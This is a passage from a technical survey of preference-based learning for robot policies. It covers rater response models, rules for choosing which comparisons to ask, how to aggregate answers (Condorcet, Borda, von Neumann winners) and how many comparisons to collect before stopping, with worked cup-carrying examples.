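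Raters may also be mistaken about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. If the organisers assume that the rater understands the grid, they will conclude that the rater wants the robot at the left edge.

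Marklund and Van Roy suggest using the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus V(end), where V is what the rater expects to follow. The organisers estimate V and the reward together from the answers. They prove that, under two axioms, the reward recovered this way matches the rater's goals even if those expectations are wrong. The method also works for raters who judge by partial return, because their V is zero everywhere.

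This flexibility requires a lot of data. On a grid of only 25 squares, with simulated raters, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. At four seconds per answer, that is nearly 17 hours of work. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the rater's expectations then cancel out. In the kitchen, the organisers could do this by pairing clips that end with the cup at the table.

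### When the wrong model changes the choice

Using the wrong model often does little harm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when raters answer by regret but the organisers assume partial return. The organisers then learn a score for each action, equal to minus its regret, and mistake it for a reward. Maximising the sum of these scores still leads to the right policy, as long as the best action in every state scores exactly zero. This may explain why the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice.

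But estimated scores are rarely exactly zero. If the robot can collect a positive total by going in a circle, the best policy according to the scores is to circle forever. Treating the scores as rewards, rather than just taking the highest-scoring action, changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, Knox and colleagues could predict which method would do better from whether the best loop's total was positive or negative and whether the task should end.

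The same flaw can affect a choice from a fixed pool. Suppose a household cares only about waiting, the pool contains the steady policy (18 seconds) and the gentle one (30 seconds), and no robot could finish in under 18. The gentle policy wastes 12 of its 30 seconds, which works out to a loss of 0.4 points per second. From one-second clips, the organisers might estimate 0 per second for the steady policy and −0.4 for the gentle one, giving totals of 0 and −12. But estimates of 2 and 1.6 fit the raters' answers equally well, and they give totals of 36 and 48, so the organisers would pick the slower robot. Clips that continue after the cup is on the table would prevent this if raters regard that time as worth nothing, but they may value it because a robot that finishes early can do something else.

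The opposite mistake is to assume that raters judge by regret when they judge by partial return. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent in a good state loses a tiny amount of reward if it stays and nothing if it leaves, but leaving takes it to a bad state where it loses a full point at every step. Raters who look only at the reward in a one-step clip prefer leaving. Organisers who take this preference as a judgment about the best decision will build an agent that leaves. When Knox and colleagues simulated both mistakes, wrongly assuming regret did more damage than wrongly assuming partial return.

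With the varying cup policy, the choice depends on whether raters judge outcomes or decisions. If they judge outcomes, they prefer its run to the gentle policy's 70% of the time. Organisers who treat those answers as judgements of the decision will choose the varying policy, even though it scores −42 and the gentle policy scores −30. Organisers who treat them as judgements of single runs, and have comparisons of enough different runs, can estimate how much raters mind each second and each millilitre, apply both estimates to each policy's average, and choose the gentle one. If a rater instead knows about the floods, they may reject even a clean 12-second run in favour of a clean 30-second one. Organisers who assume partial return can interpret that answer only as a mistake or a preference for slow robots, and enough such answers would lead them to pick the slowest policy in the pool.

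## How the next comparison is chosen

One answer to "A or B?" conveys little, so the choice of pair matters. If the organisers pick pairs at random, many answers will only confirm what they already believe, for example that a household prefers a dry floor to a flooded one. A selection rule scores possible questions before anyone answers them. For each answer the rater might give, most rules calculate what the organisers would then believe and how much of an improvement that would be. They then average the improvements, weighted by how likely each answer is. The rules differ mainly in how they measure improvement.

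### Looking for disagreement

Wilson and colleagues tested two rules in 2012. Both start from a belief about which policy the expert has in mind. The first, *query by disagreement*, works like this:

1. Draw a starting state at random, and draw two policies from the current belief.
2. Simulate short runs of both policies from that state and measure how far apart they are on average:

   g = average of Σₜ (‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖)

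Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t of one run, and s′ₜ and a′ₜ are those of the other.
3. If g is above a threshold, show the rater one run of each policy. Otherwise go back to step 1. If no draw passes after a set number of attempts, use the pair that differed most.

The threshold is the gap at which the response model gives a 95% chance of a correct answer. Two cup-carrying policies may behave identically on an empty floor but differently when a chair is in the way, so this rule would select the scene with the chair rather than the empty floor.

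The second rule, *expected belief change*, generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should move the belief furthest:

score = Σ_y P(y) Σ_θ |P(θ) − P(θ | y)|

Here y is the answer and θ is a possible target policy. Suppose there are two equally likely target policies, and either answer about a pair would change their probabilities to 73% and 27%. The pair's score is then 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.46. Another pair whose answer would change the probabilities to 95% and 5% scores 0.90, so the rule selects that pair instead.

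A program that knew the target policy answered the questions, with some random mistakes. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, it took more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 chosen by expected belief change. Many policies in this task behave almost identically, so the random pairs were often hard to tell apart. Both rules also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link robot, random questions found the target after 25 answers, which left little to improve. On bicycle balancing, the rules made hardly any difference.

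The random baseline was weak because it drew its policies from the starting belief, ignoring earlier answers, while both rules drew theirs from the updated belief. Some of the tenfold saving in Mountain Car may therefore come from better candidates rather than better pairing. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

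### Mutual information

Many later methods use *mutual information*, which is the amount an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the rater's utility. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If w stands for the weights in the rater's utility, then

information = H(w) − expected H(w | answer)

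The same quantity can be written the other way round:

information = H(answer) − expected H(answer | w)

The second version is usually easier to compute. Its first term is large when the organisers can't predict the answer. Its second term is the unpredictability that would remain if they knew the rater's utility exactly, because raters make mistakes. In practice the organisers draw M sets of weights from their belief and use the estimate given in *Asking Smarter Questions*:

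information ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_w P(y | w) log₂ [M P(y | w) / Σ_w′ P(y | w′)]

### An informative question that can't change the choice

Mutual information rewards learning anything about the rater's utility, whether or not it affects which policy is best. Suppose the organisers are choosing between the fast, steady and gentle cup policies, and they have narrowed the household down to two equally likely possibilities. A spilled millilitre is as bad as either 1.7 or 2.3 seconds of waiting:

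| Policy | Utility at 1.7 s per ml | Utility at 2.3 s per ml |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (10 s, 10 ml) | −27 | −33 |
| Steady (18 s, 5 ml) | −26.5 | −29.5 |
| Gentle (30 s, 0 ml) | −30 | −30 |

The steady policy is best under both hypotheses, which disagree only about second and third place. Yet "fast or gentle?" is by far the most informative question. With β = 1, the household picks the fast policy 95% of the time under the first hypothesis and 5% of the time under the second. The organisers can't predict the answer at all, so their uncertainty about it is 1 bit, and knowing which hypothesis was true would reduce that to 0.28 bits. The question is therefore expected to give 0.72 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, against 0.16 for either question about the steady policy. But asking it is a waste, because the organisers will choose the steady policy whatever the household answers.

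Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a spilled millilitre is as bad as 4 seconds, with the other two possibilities at 45% each. At 4 seconds the gentle policy wins, with −30 against −38 for the steady one and −50 for the fast one. The last column below shows how much the utility of the chosen policy would rise on average if the organisers made their choice after one answer:

| Question | Information | Average gain in the choice |
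|---|---|---|
| Fast or gentle? | 0.74 bits | 0.51 |
| Steady or gentle? | 0.34 bits | 0.67 |
| Fast or steady? | 0.17 bits | 0 |

The first question is no longer useless, because an answer of "gentle" makes the 4-second possibility more likely. But asking "steady or gentle?" improves the choice more, even though it provides less than half as much information.

### Scoring questions by the choice they lead to

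In *APRIL*, where the expert always compares a new run with the best one so far, Akrour and colleagues score questions by how good the resulting choice should be. The *expected utility of selection* is the average utility of whichever of the two runs is better:

EUS = average over w of max(w·u_new, w·u_best)

Here u_new and u_best are the feature lists of the two runs, and the average covers all the weights w that fit the earlier answers. In the example with three possibilities, the steady policy is the best so far. The fast policy has an EUS of −29.0, which is no better than keeping the steady policy without asking. The gentle policy has an EUS of −28.2, so the next question is "steady or gentle?". "Fast or gentle?" can't come up, because every question includes the best policy so far.

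Averaging over every possible set of weights takes too long when there are many features. Akrour and colleagues therefore divide the possible weights into those that favour the new run and those that favour the old one, and represent each group by a single set of weights near its centre, w⁺ and w⁻:

approximate EUS = average over runs of [w⁺·u_new / F(w⁺) + w⁻·u_best / F(w⁻)]

F comes from the calculation that finds each centre. It is larger when the group occupies a smaller region, so dividing by F gives less weight to a group that is less likely to contain the truth.

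In a test of the approximation, a program used a hidden utility function to rank options from a set of 1,000. Each option had 10 to 100 features. The approximation did about as well as a direct estimate based on 10,000 sampled weights. As the number of features rose, the approximation got gradually worse and random selection caught up with it.

The tests on full control tasks, which also used a program as the expert, provide less evidence about the selection rule. They compared *APRIL* with the demonstration-based method and with CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method, which never caught up with *APRIL* within the number of rankings tested. But they did not include a version of *APRIL* with randomly chosen questions, so they can't show how much of its success came from choosing the questions well.

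### When the options may change

Information about the second-best policy is useful if the winner is later ruled out, for example because it fails a safety check. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this kind of case in simulation. They study devices that physically assist people, such as exoskeletons. Here, a policy is a group of control settings whose effect on a particular user is unknown until that user tries them.

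The method therefore learns two things together: how the settings affect the user, and how much the user values each effect. In each round the user tries one new policy and compares it with the previous one. The selection rule, *boundary lookahead*, first collects a set Z of policies that the organisers can't yet confidently rank against the previous one. It then imagines trying each candidate τ, updates both estimates for every likely result, and calculates how much uncertainty about Z would remain:

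score(τ) = U(Z now) − expected U(Z after trying τ)

U is the average mutual information that questions about the policies in Z would still provide. A high score means that trying τ should settle many open questions, including questions about policies the user hasn't tried.

With 30 simulated users, the team counted how many questions each rule needed before the model wrongly predicted only 10% of new comparisons:

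| Rule | Questions | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Even 14 hours is a lot to ask of one person. Much of that time is spent separating options the user values almost equally, which matters little for choosing a policy. On a test set without the closest pairs, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions. Mutual information did worse as the number of outcomes grew, and with the largest number tested it needed more questions than random selection.

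Park and Collins also measured how far the final policy fell short of the best one after 1,000 questions. Boundary lookahead was no better than mutual information when every policy remained available, but it came closest to the best available policy when they restricted the control settings in 210 different ways, as a new device or safety limit might. Boundary lookahead therefore seems worth the extra computation for organisers who expect to choose again from different options, and less so for those making a single choice from a fixed set.

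### Searching for the point of indifference

Shao and colleagues take a different approach, in which the questions measure the rater's trade-offs directly. They assume that the organisers know the k objectives and can calculate the best policy for any weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the policy that does best on each objective, and let the rater compare these policies to find a favourite. This favourite is the benchmark.
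2. Add policies whose value vectors point in new directions, until combinations of the chosen vectors can produce the value vector of any policy. These are the *basis policies*. They don't have to be good ones, because their only purpose is to measure the weights.
3. For each of the other basis policies, find out what fraction of the benchmark's value it is worth. To do this, mix the benchmark with a policy that does nothing, and adjust the mixture until the rater sees no difference.
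4. Solve the resulting equations for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

The method needs objectives on which more is better, and a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on all of them. Penalties for time and spillage won't work, because staying still would beat every other policy. Suppose instead that the robot is carrying a 40-millilitre espresso, and the objectives are the seconds saved out of a 40-second limit and the millilitres delivered. The fast policy saves 30 seconds and delivers 30 millilitres, while the gentle policy saves 10 seconds and delivers all 40.

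The household values a millilitre as much as 3.5 seconds, though the organisers don't know this. The fast policy is then worth 30 + 3.5 × 30 = 135 and the gentle one 10 + 3.5 × 40 = 150. The household picks the gentle policy in the first question, which makes it the benchmark. The organisers then offer the fast policy against a mixture that uses the gentle policy with some probability and otherwise brings no coffee. Each answer halves the range of possible probabilities. Suppose the household can't tell the difference between options within 1 point of each other:

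| Chance of the gentle policy | Value of the mixture | Value of the fast policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 135 | Fast |
| 75% | 112.5 | 135 | Fast |
| 87.5% | 131.3 | 135 | Fast |
| 93.75% | 140.6 | 135 | Mixture |
| 90.6% | 135.9 | 135 | No difference |

The fast policy is therefore worth about 0.906 of the gentle one. If r is the value of a millilitre in seconds, then

30 + 30r = 0.906 × (10 + 40r)

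This gives r ≈ 3.35, which is close to the true 3.5. It is also well above 2.4, where the gentle policy becomes the best of the three, so six answers were enough to choose correctly.

In general the procedure needs O(k log(k/ε)) questions, where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in utility that the rater notices. The number of questions grows slightly faster than k, and halving ε adds only about one question per objective. It doesn't depend on how many policies exist. Shao and colleagues point out that an earlier result implies a much higher minimum, proportional to the number of options, for methods that compare only the options on offer. Their method avoids this limit by asking about mixtures that nobody intends to use.

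For one version of the method, the paper proves that the chosen policy's shortfall is at most of order k^(13/6) ε^(1/3). Because the bound depends on the cube root of ε, halving it requires a rater who notices differences eight times smaller. The paper leaves open whether a better bound is possible.

The procedure requires the rater's utility to be a weighted sum of the objectives, with no negative weights. The rater has to treat a 10% chance of no coffee as exactly 10% as bad as no coffee, although people tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight. They also have to answer correctly whenever the difference exceeds ε and say "no difference" whenever it doesn't.

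This last assumption is the least realistic, because the search moves towards pairs that are hard to judge. In the third question above, the two options are less than 4 points apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 0.3, a rater would get it wrong about a quarter of the time. After a wrong answer, the search would stay between 75% and 87.5%, where the fast policy is always more than 3 points better. A household that answered correctly from then on would never say "no difference", so the algorithm as written would never stop. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer would make this less likely, but would need more questions.

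### Why uncertain questions are often hard

Other selection rules can also produce difficult questions. Suppose the organisers have learned that a household considers a spilled millilitre about as bad as two seconds of waiting. They can predict its answer whenever one option is clearly better at that rate. They still can't predict its answer when the two options come out nearly equal, as fast and gentle do, and the household finds those pairs hard to judge for the same reason.

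*CRED* describes a rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer. This rule gives two identical runs the maximum score of 1 bit, because the rater can only guess. Mutual information gives that pair a score of zero, because the answer would be just as unpredictable if the organisers knew the rater's utility perfectly. Mutual information favours questions that the organisers can't answer but the rater can, which researchers sometimes call *easy questions*.

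Mutual information can recognise an easy question only if the response model describes what people find easy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference in utility matters. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are also unreliable when the options are too far apart to have much in common. They assume that the rater has an ideal option, and they let the size of the rater's errors grow with distance from it:

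P(A over B) = logistic[(d_B² − d_A²) / (σ√(d_A⁴ + d_B⁴))]

Here d_A and d_B are the distances of the two options from the ideal. With σ = 0.3, a rater choosing between options at distances 1 and 2 picks the closer one 92% of the time, but only 61% of the time at distances 10 and 11. If the errors were the same size at every distance, the second pair would be easier to tell apart, because its squared distances differ by more.

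The formula doesn't quite match the argument, because it predicts the most reliable answers when one option is ideal and the other is extremely far from ideal. It penalises pairs in which both options are poor, rather than pairs whose options are very different. Nadagouda and colleagues also present the claim about people as a matter of experience and don't test it.

Their method computes the best question directly instead of scoring a long list of pairs. The two options should lie on opposite sides of the current best guess at the ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. They should differ in the direction where the guess is most uncertain, and they should be a moderate distance apart. A short numerical search finds that distance. For example, if the organisers think a household's ideal robot speed is around 0.5 metres per second, they might offer 0.35 and 0.65. A moderate distance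 is better because the rater could hardly tell 0.49 from 0.51 and might dislike both 0.05 and 0.95.

In simulations, this method beat random questions. It also beat an older way of generating questions when answers were noisy, though the older method assumes a different response model. In tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, it gave the lowest tracking error. That task suits the method because every combination of settings is a usable policy. But with a pool of three cup robots, the ideal question may involve behaviour that none of them can produce.

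### Changing the scene

Sometimes no pair of runs in the current surroundings would reveal what the organisers want to know. If the floor is clear, a robot that cares about avoiding chairs looks the same as one that doesn't. *CRED* therefore chooses the scene as well as the two runs:

1. Draw many guesses at the rater's weights from the current belief, and keep a few that differ greatly.
2. Propose a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table.
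3. For each guess, compute the best run in that scene.
4. Score every pair of these runs by mutual information, and record the best score for the scene.
5. Use the scores so far to propose a more promising scene, and repeat from step 3. When the search ends, show the rater the best pair found.

Each run is the right behaviour for some plausible rater, so the actual rater compares sensible alternatives rather than random movements. *CRED* needs only a belief about the weights, whereas Solomon and colleagues' search for the most contrasting board needs true scores.

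The measure of success is the correlation between the true and the estimated utility over a range of feature values. With ten simulated users, the final correlations were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing a route. A baseline that stayed in one scene and showed small variations on its current best guess levelled off at about 0.6.

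The researchers then tested the method on 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. These are the median results for the full method and for a baseline that showed random runs in random scenes:

| Measure | Full method | Random runs and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 |
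| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 |

The difference on the table task was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the random baseline had done about as well as the full method in the simulations. Its routes didn't have to reach the goal, so their features varied widely, but this also made them harder for people to interpret. The simulated users didn't have this difficulty because they compared numbers, so the simulations made the random questions look better than they were.

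The researchers told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested how well people can communicate a given preference. It also measured how accurate the estimated utility was, not whether that estimate led to the best choice from a set of policies. Organisers with a fixed pool of policies could still use the idea by running the fast and gentle robots with a chair placed where their behaviour should differ most. Searching over scenes takes a lot of computing time, though, and a preference expressed in an unusual scene must also hold in the ordinary kitchen.

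### Telling the rater what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* starts with a person demonstrating a task to a robot, and sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Almost all the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by mutual information leads to questions about them. The robot can also tell the rater which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those, since a well-chosen question can still fail if the rater is looking at something else.

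In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the adjusted belief led to 13.0% higher reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain for any one set-up was 30.8%, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two coffee-carrying tasks, with and without the adjusted belief and with and without explanations. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. The researchers told participants the goals of the task and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so a real system may do worse.

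Directing the rater's attention can also remove information needed to choose between policies. If the robot asks a household to look only at spills, the household will prefer the gentle run to the fast one, however much it dislikes waiting. In the simulations, when only one feature was unclear, learning with explanations improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. The paper suggests widening the rater's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but does not test this.

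### Choosing questions from recorded runs

Producing new runs for every question may be too slow or too dangerous, in which case the organisers have to choose from recordings. With 1,000 recorded runs there are 499,500 possible pairs, and scoring all of them after every answer takes a long time. One way to reduce the waiting is to choose several questions at once, which Bıyık's thesis covers under the name "batch-mode" querying.

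Nadagouda and colleagues save time by computing the ideal question first and then looking for a recorded pair that resembles it. They judge each pair as a whole, because replacing each ideal option separately with the most similar recording can introduce unwanted differences. If the ideal pair differs only in speed, the two closest recordings may also differ in spillage, and the answer will no longer isolate the rater's view of speed. They shortlist the pairs that should lose the least information compared with the ideal, and calculate mutual information only for those. For data with many features, a version that needs less computation shortlists pairs by how well their midpoint and difference match those of the ideal pair.

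In a simulation with 500 items described by ten features, matching each option separately worked as well as the new method. With only 100 items, separate matching stopped improving after a while, but the new method continued to perform as well as a full search of all pairs. The version that needs less computation also learned to predict one person's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts about as well as a full search did, and it chose its questions much faster.

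Comparisons drawn from recorded runs can only cover situations that occurred in those runs. *CRED* criticizes methods that rely on stored runs for this limitation, since rare situations are often the ones that distinguish one possible utility from another. If the chair was never in the way during recording, the household can't say how it wants the robot to handle it.

A household's answers about recorded runs can show how it weighs time against spillage, even if none of the candidate policies produced those runs. To choose a policy using those weights, the organisers also need each candidate's average time and spillage, which they can get only by running the candidates or predicting how they would behave.

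## How comparisons are added up and when to stop

After a few hundred comparisons of the fast, steady and gentle cup policies, the organisers need to pick one policy. They have to decide how to add up the answers and whether they have enough.

One way to add up comparisons is to count wins. The *win rate* of policy A against policy B is the share of their comparisons that A won. A "no difference" answer can again count as half a vote for each policy. Counting requires no theory about raters, but a policy's overall win rate depends on which opponents it faced, so a mediocre policy looks good if the selection rule mostly paired it with bad ones.

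Another way is to fit utilities to all the answers together, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. If steady usually beats fast and fast usually beats gentle, the fitted utilities rank steady above gentle, even if nobody has compared those two. This takes fewer questions and corrects for some policies having faced stronger opponents than others, but only if a single scale can explain the answers, which isn't always the case.

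Organisers can identify the best policy from win rates or fitted utilities. Researchers study this as a *dueling-bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the methods. Those that minimise cumulative regret end up comparing the best option with itself. Methods that only identify the best option treat every comparison as taking equal effort, which suits organisers whose main constraint is the raters' time.

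### What counts as winning

With only two policies, the winner is the one with more than half the votes. With three or more, there are several definitions:

- The *Condorcet winner* is a policy that beats every other policy, meaning that it wins more than half of their comparisons.
- A policy's *Borda score* is its average win rate against the other policies, counting each opponent equally. The Borda winner has the highest score.
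- The *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other policies, by any margin.
- The *von Neumann winner* is a way of choosing a policy at random that wins at least half the time against any single policy.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced the last of these. If w(a) is the probability of choosing policy a, the condition is

Σₐ w(a) P(a beats b) ≥ 1/2 for every policy b

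A theorem by John von Neumann about two-player games guarantees that such probabilities exist. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gives it a probability of 1.

The definitions can give different winners even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose 51 households consider a spilled millilitre as bad as 1.5 seconds of waiting, and 49 consider it as bad as 2.2 seconds. The first group ranks the policies fast, steady, gentle, and the second ranks them steady, gentle, fast. The fast policy beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the steady policy has a higher Borda score, 74.5% compared with 51%, because everyone prefers it to the gentle one.

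Here the Borda winner seems the better choice. If the steady policy is picked over the fast one, each of the 51 households loses the equivalent of half a second and each of the other 49 gains the equivalent of three seconds. But the Borda result depends on the gentle policy, which no household ranks first. If the organisers remove it from the pool, the fast policy wins under every definition.

### Three raters who go round in a circle

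Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three raters have these rankings:

- Ana: fast, steady, gentle
- Ben: steady, gentle, fast
- Cleo: gentle, fast, steady

Cleo's ranking can't come from any weighting of time and spillage, so suppose she also dislikes the noise the steady policy makes. Fast beats steady by two votes to one, because Ana and Cleo prefer it. Steady beats gentle and gentle beats fast by the same margin. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle.

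The second column below shows what each rule returns, if every pair gets the same number of comparisons. The third shows what happens if the pool also contains a copy of the fast policy, such as a slightly later version from the same training run:

| Rule | Three policies | With a second copy of fast |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | None |
| Borda score | All tie at 50% | Gentle wins with 56% |
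| Copeland winner | All tie with one win | Gentle wins with two wins |
| Bradley-Terry scores | All equal | Gentle has the highest |
| von Neumann winner | Each policy a third of the time | The two copies share fast's third |

Gentle wins in the third column only because it gets credit twice for beating the same policy. Dudík and colleagues regard this sensitivity to copies as a serious flaw in the Borda and Copeland rules. The von Neumann winner avoids this flaw.

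No single utility scale can represent the cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy wins more than half the time only if its utility is higher, so fast would need a higher utility than steady, steady a higher one than gentle, and gentle a higher one than fast. Even with more answers, the model's best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, when the real figure is 67%.

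If the pairs get unequal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores may even put one policy ahead. With 300 answers about fast and steady and 30 about each of the other pairs, fast comes first, gentle second and steady last. The raters' preferences are the same as before, but fast comes first because the organisers asked so often about the comparison it wins. A rule that picks informative questions can easily produce such uneven numbers, so it is worth checking the fitted scores against the raw win rate for each pair.

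A single rater can also produce a cycle if the policies' runs vary. Suppose policy A's runs are worth 2, 4 or 9 to the rater with equal probability, policy B's are worth 1, 6 or 8, and policy C's are worth 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five comparisons out of nine.

There is some evidence from web search on how often cycles occur. Dudík and colleagues took random groups from 136 programs that rank search results and compared them using simulated clicks. Larger groups had a Condorcet winner less often. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) used sampled preferences from the same kind of task and found that the Copeland winner overlapped with the von Neumann winner 99.94% of the time but with the Borda winner only 51% of the time. Pools of robot policies may behave differently, but organisers should choose their rule before they see the answers.

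### Is a mixture an acceptable answer?

The von Neumann winner for Ana, Ben and Cleo is a robot that picks one of the three policies at random before each run. If they share a kitchen, this is a fair compromise, because each gets their favourite a third of the time. They don't need a group winner if they have separate kitchens, since each can have their favourite policy.

With a mixture, people near the robot can't learn what to expect, and anyone checking the robot's safety has to test every policy it might use. The guarantee is also limited, because in the cycle the mixture only ties with each policy, and the guarantee doesn't account for how much people mind when the policy they prefer loses a comparison.

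The calculation also assumes that a mixture's chance of winning is the average of its policies' chances. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) questions this with an example of two policies for a self-driving car. Policy A is comfortable, policy B is fast, and 60% of people prefer A. If the assumption held, a half-and-half mixture would beat A only 45% of the time. But in the example, most people prefer the mixture to either policy alone, perhaps because it is acceptably comfortable and fast. The example is illustrative, but the paper reports a similar pattern in its user study.

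Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies separately on each criterion. The organisers set a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed. The method then finds the mixture of policies, called the *Blackwell winner*, that comes closest to the target against its toughest opponent. In the driving study, people preferred it overall to the von Neumann winner. However, the method requires more questions, and somebody has to choose the target.

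A mixture of policies can be a good answer if the same people will use the robot many times and don't mind its behaviour changing from run to run. For a single important run, it just means picking a policy at random. If the organisers must name one policy and the answers form a cycle, they should report that there is no clear winner and choose on other grounds, such as cost or safety.

### How many comparisons it takes

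Close contests need far more comparisons than one-sided ones. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a limit on how far an observed win rate is likely to be from the true one. After n independent comparisons,

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε²

To separate a win rate of 55% from an even 50%, ε must be 0.05, so n is 738. The table also shows how long the answers would take at 4 seconds each, about the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors with short clips, and at 44 seconds each, the speed in Shankar and colleagues' kitchen study:

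| Observed win rate | Comparisons | At 4 s each | At 44 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 18,445 | 20 hours | 225 hours |
| 55% | 738 | 49 minutes | 9 hours |
| 60% | 185 | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 3 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 12 | 48 seconds | 9 minutes |

Halving the gap from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons. If two policies are exactly equal, no number is enough.

These figures are rough guides. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives only about 385 comparisons for the 55% row. But the table uses the *observed* win rate. If the true rate is 55%, about half of all experiments will show a lower rate, so organisers who want to be nearly certain of detecting the difference need about four times as many comparisons.

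The organisers can decide in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore, and stop once the leading policy is unlikely to be worse than any other by more than that. They can then avoid using 225 hours of rater time to establish a 51% win rate between two policies that are almost equally good.

### Checking the results early

With the formula above, checking the results as they come in and stopping as soon as one policy is clearly ahead makes mistakes more likely, because each check is another chance for a policy to be ahead by luck. For example, a standard test with a 5% error rate has about a 14% chance of a false positive if the organisers check it five times at even intervals. Adding more comparisons after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

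Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP for robot evaluations, which often have only 10 to 60 trials. With 60 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality can't separate an even match from an observed win rate below about 68%. STEP works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, the evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials.
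2. Each policy does one trial, and the evaluator records whether it succeeded.
3. The test looks at each policy's number of successes so far. It declares one policy better, declares the other better, or asks for another trial of each.
4. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the test makes no decision.

Stopping rules divide the permitted risk of error among all the possible stopping points, so easy comparisons end early and hard ones continue. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier tests that allow early stopping. It compares success rates, so organisers would have to adapt it before using it on preferences.

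### Racing

With several policies, organisers can save more time by dropping the clear losers. *Racing* methods compare all the candidates at first and stop spending comparisons on any question that is already settled. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for preferences that looks for the policies with the most Copeland wins:

1. Run each policy that is still in an undecided pair once more.
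2. Update the win rate for each undecided pair, counting half a win each if neither run is better.
3. Put an interval around each win rate:

   win rate ± √(ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2n))

Here K is the number of policies, n is the number of runs of each so far, n_max is the maximum number of runs, and δ is the acceptable chance of any mistake. A pair counts as decided if its interval lies entirely above or below 50%. The procedure keeps a policy if its place among the best is already certain, and discards it if enough others are certain to beat more opponents than it does. It repeats until nothing relevant is undecided or the runs reach n_max.

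The term K²n_max widens the intervals to account for checking every pair in every round. With three policies, a maximum of 3,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the term raises the number of rounds needed to settle a comparison from 47 to 174 when the observed win rate is 70%, and from 738 to 2,779 when the rate is 55%.

Racing can still greatly reduce the number of comparisons. Suppose the fast policy loses to each of the other two 70% of the time, and steady beats gentle 55% of the time. If every round compares all three pairs, it takes 2,779 rounds, or 8,337 comparisons, to settle steady against gentle. A race settles both of the fast policy's pairs after 174 rounds, then compares only steady and gentle, and finishes with 3,127 comparisons in total.

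The published method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other, which would be far too expensive with human raters. After 174 runs of each policy, that makes 30,276 comparisons per pair of policies. This didn't matter in the paper's experiments because a computer program made the judgments. But the interval depends only on the number of runs, so organisers can have people compare each run with just one run of the other policy and still use the same interval.

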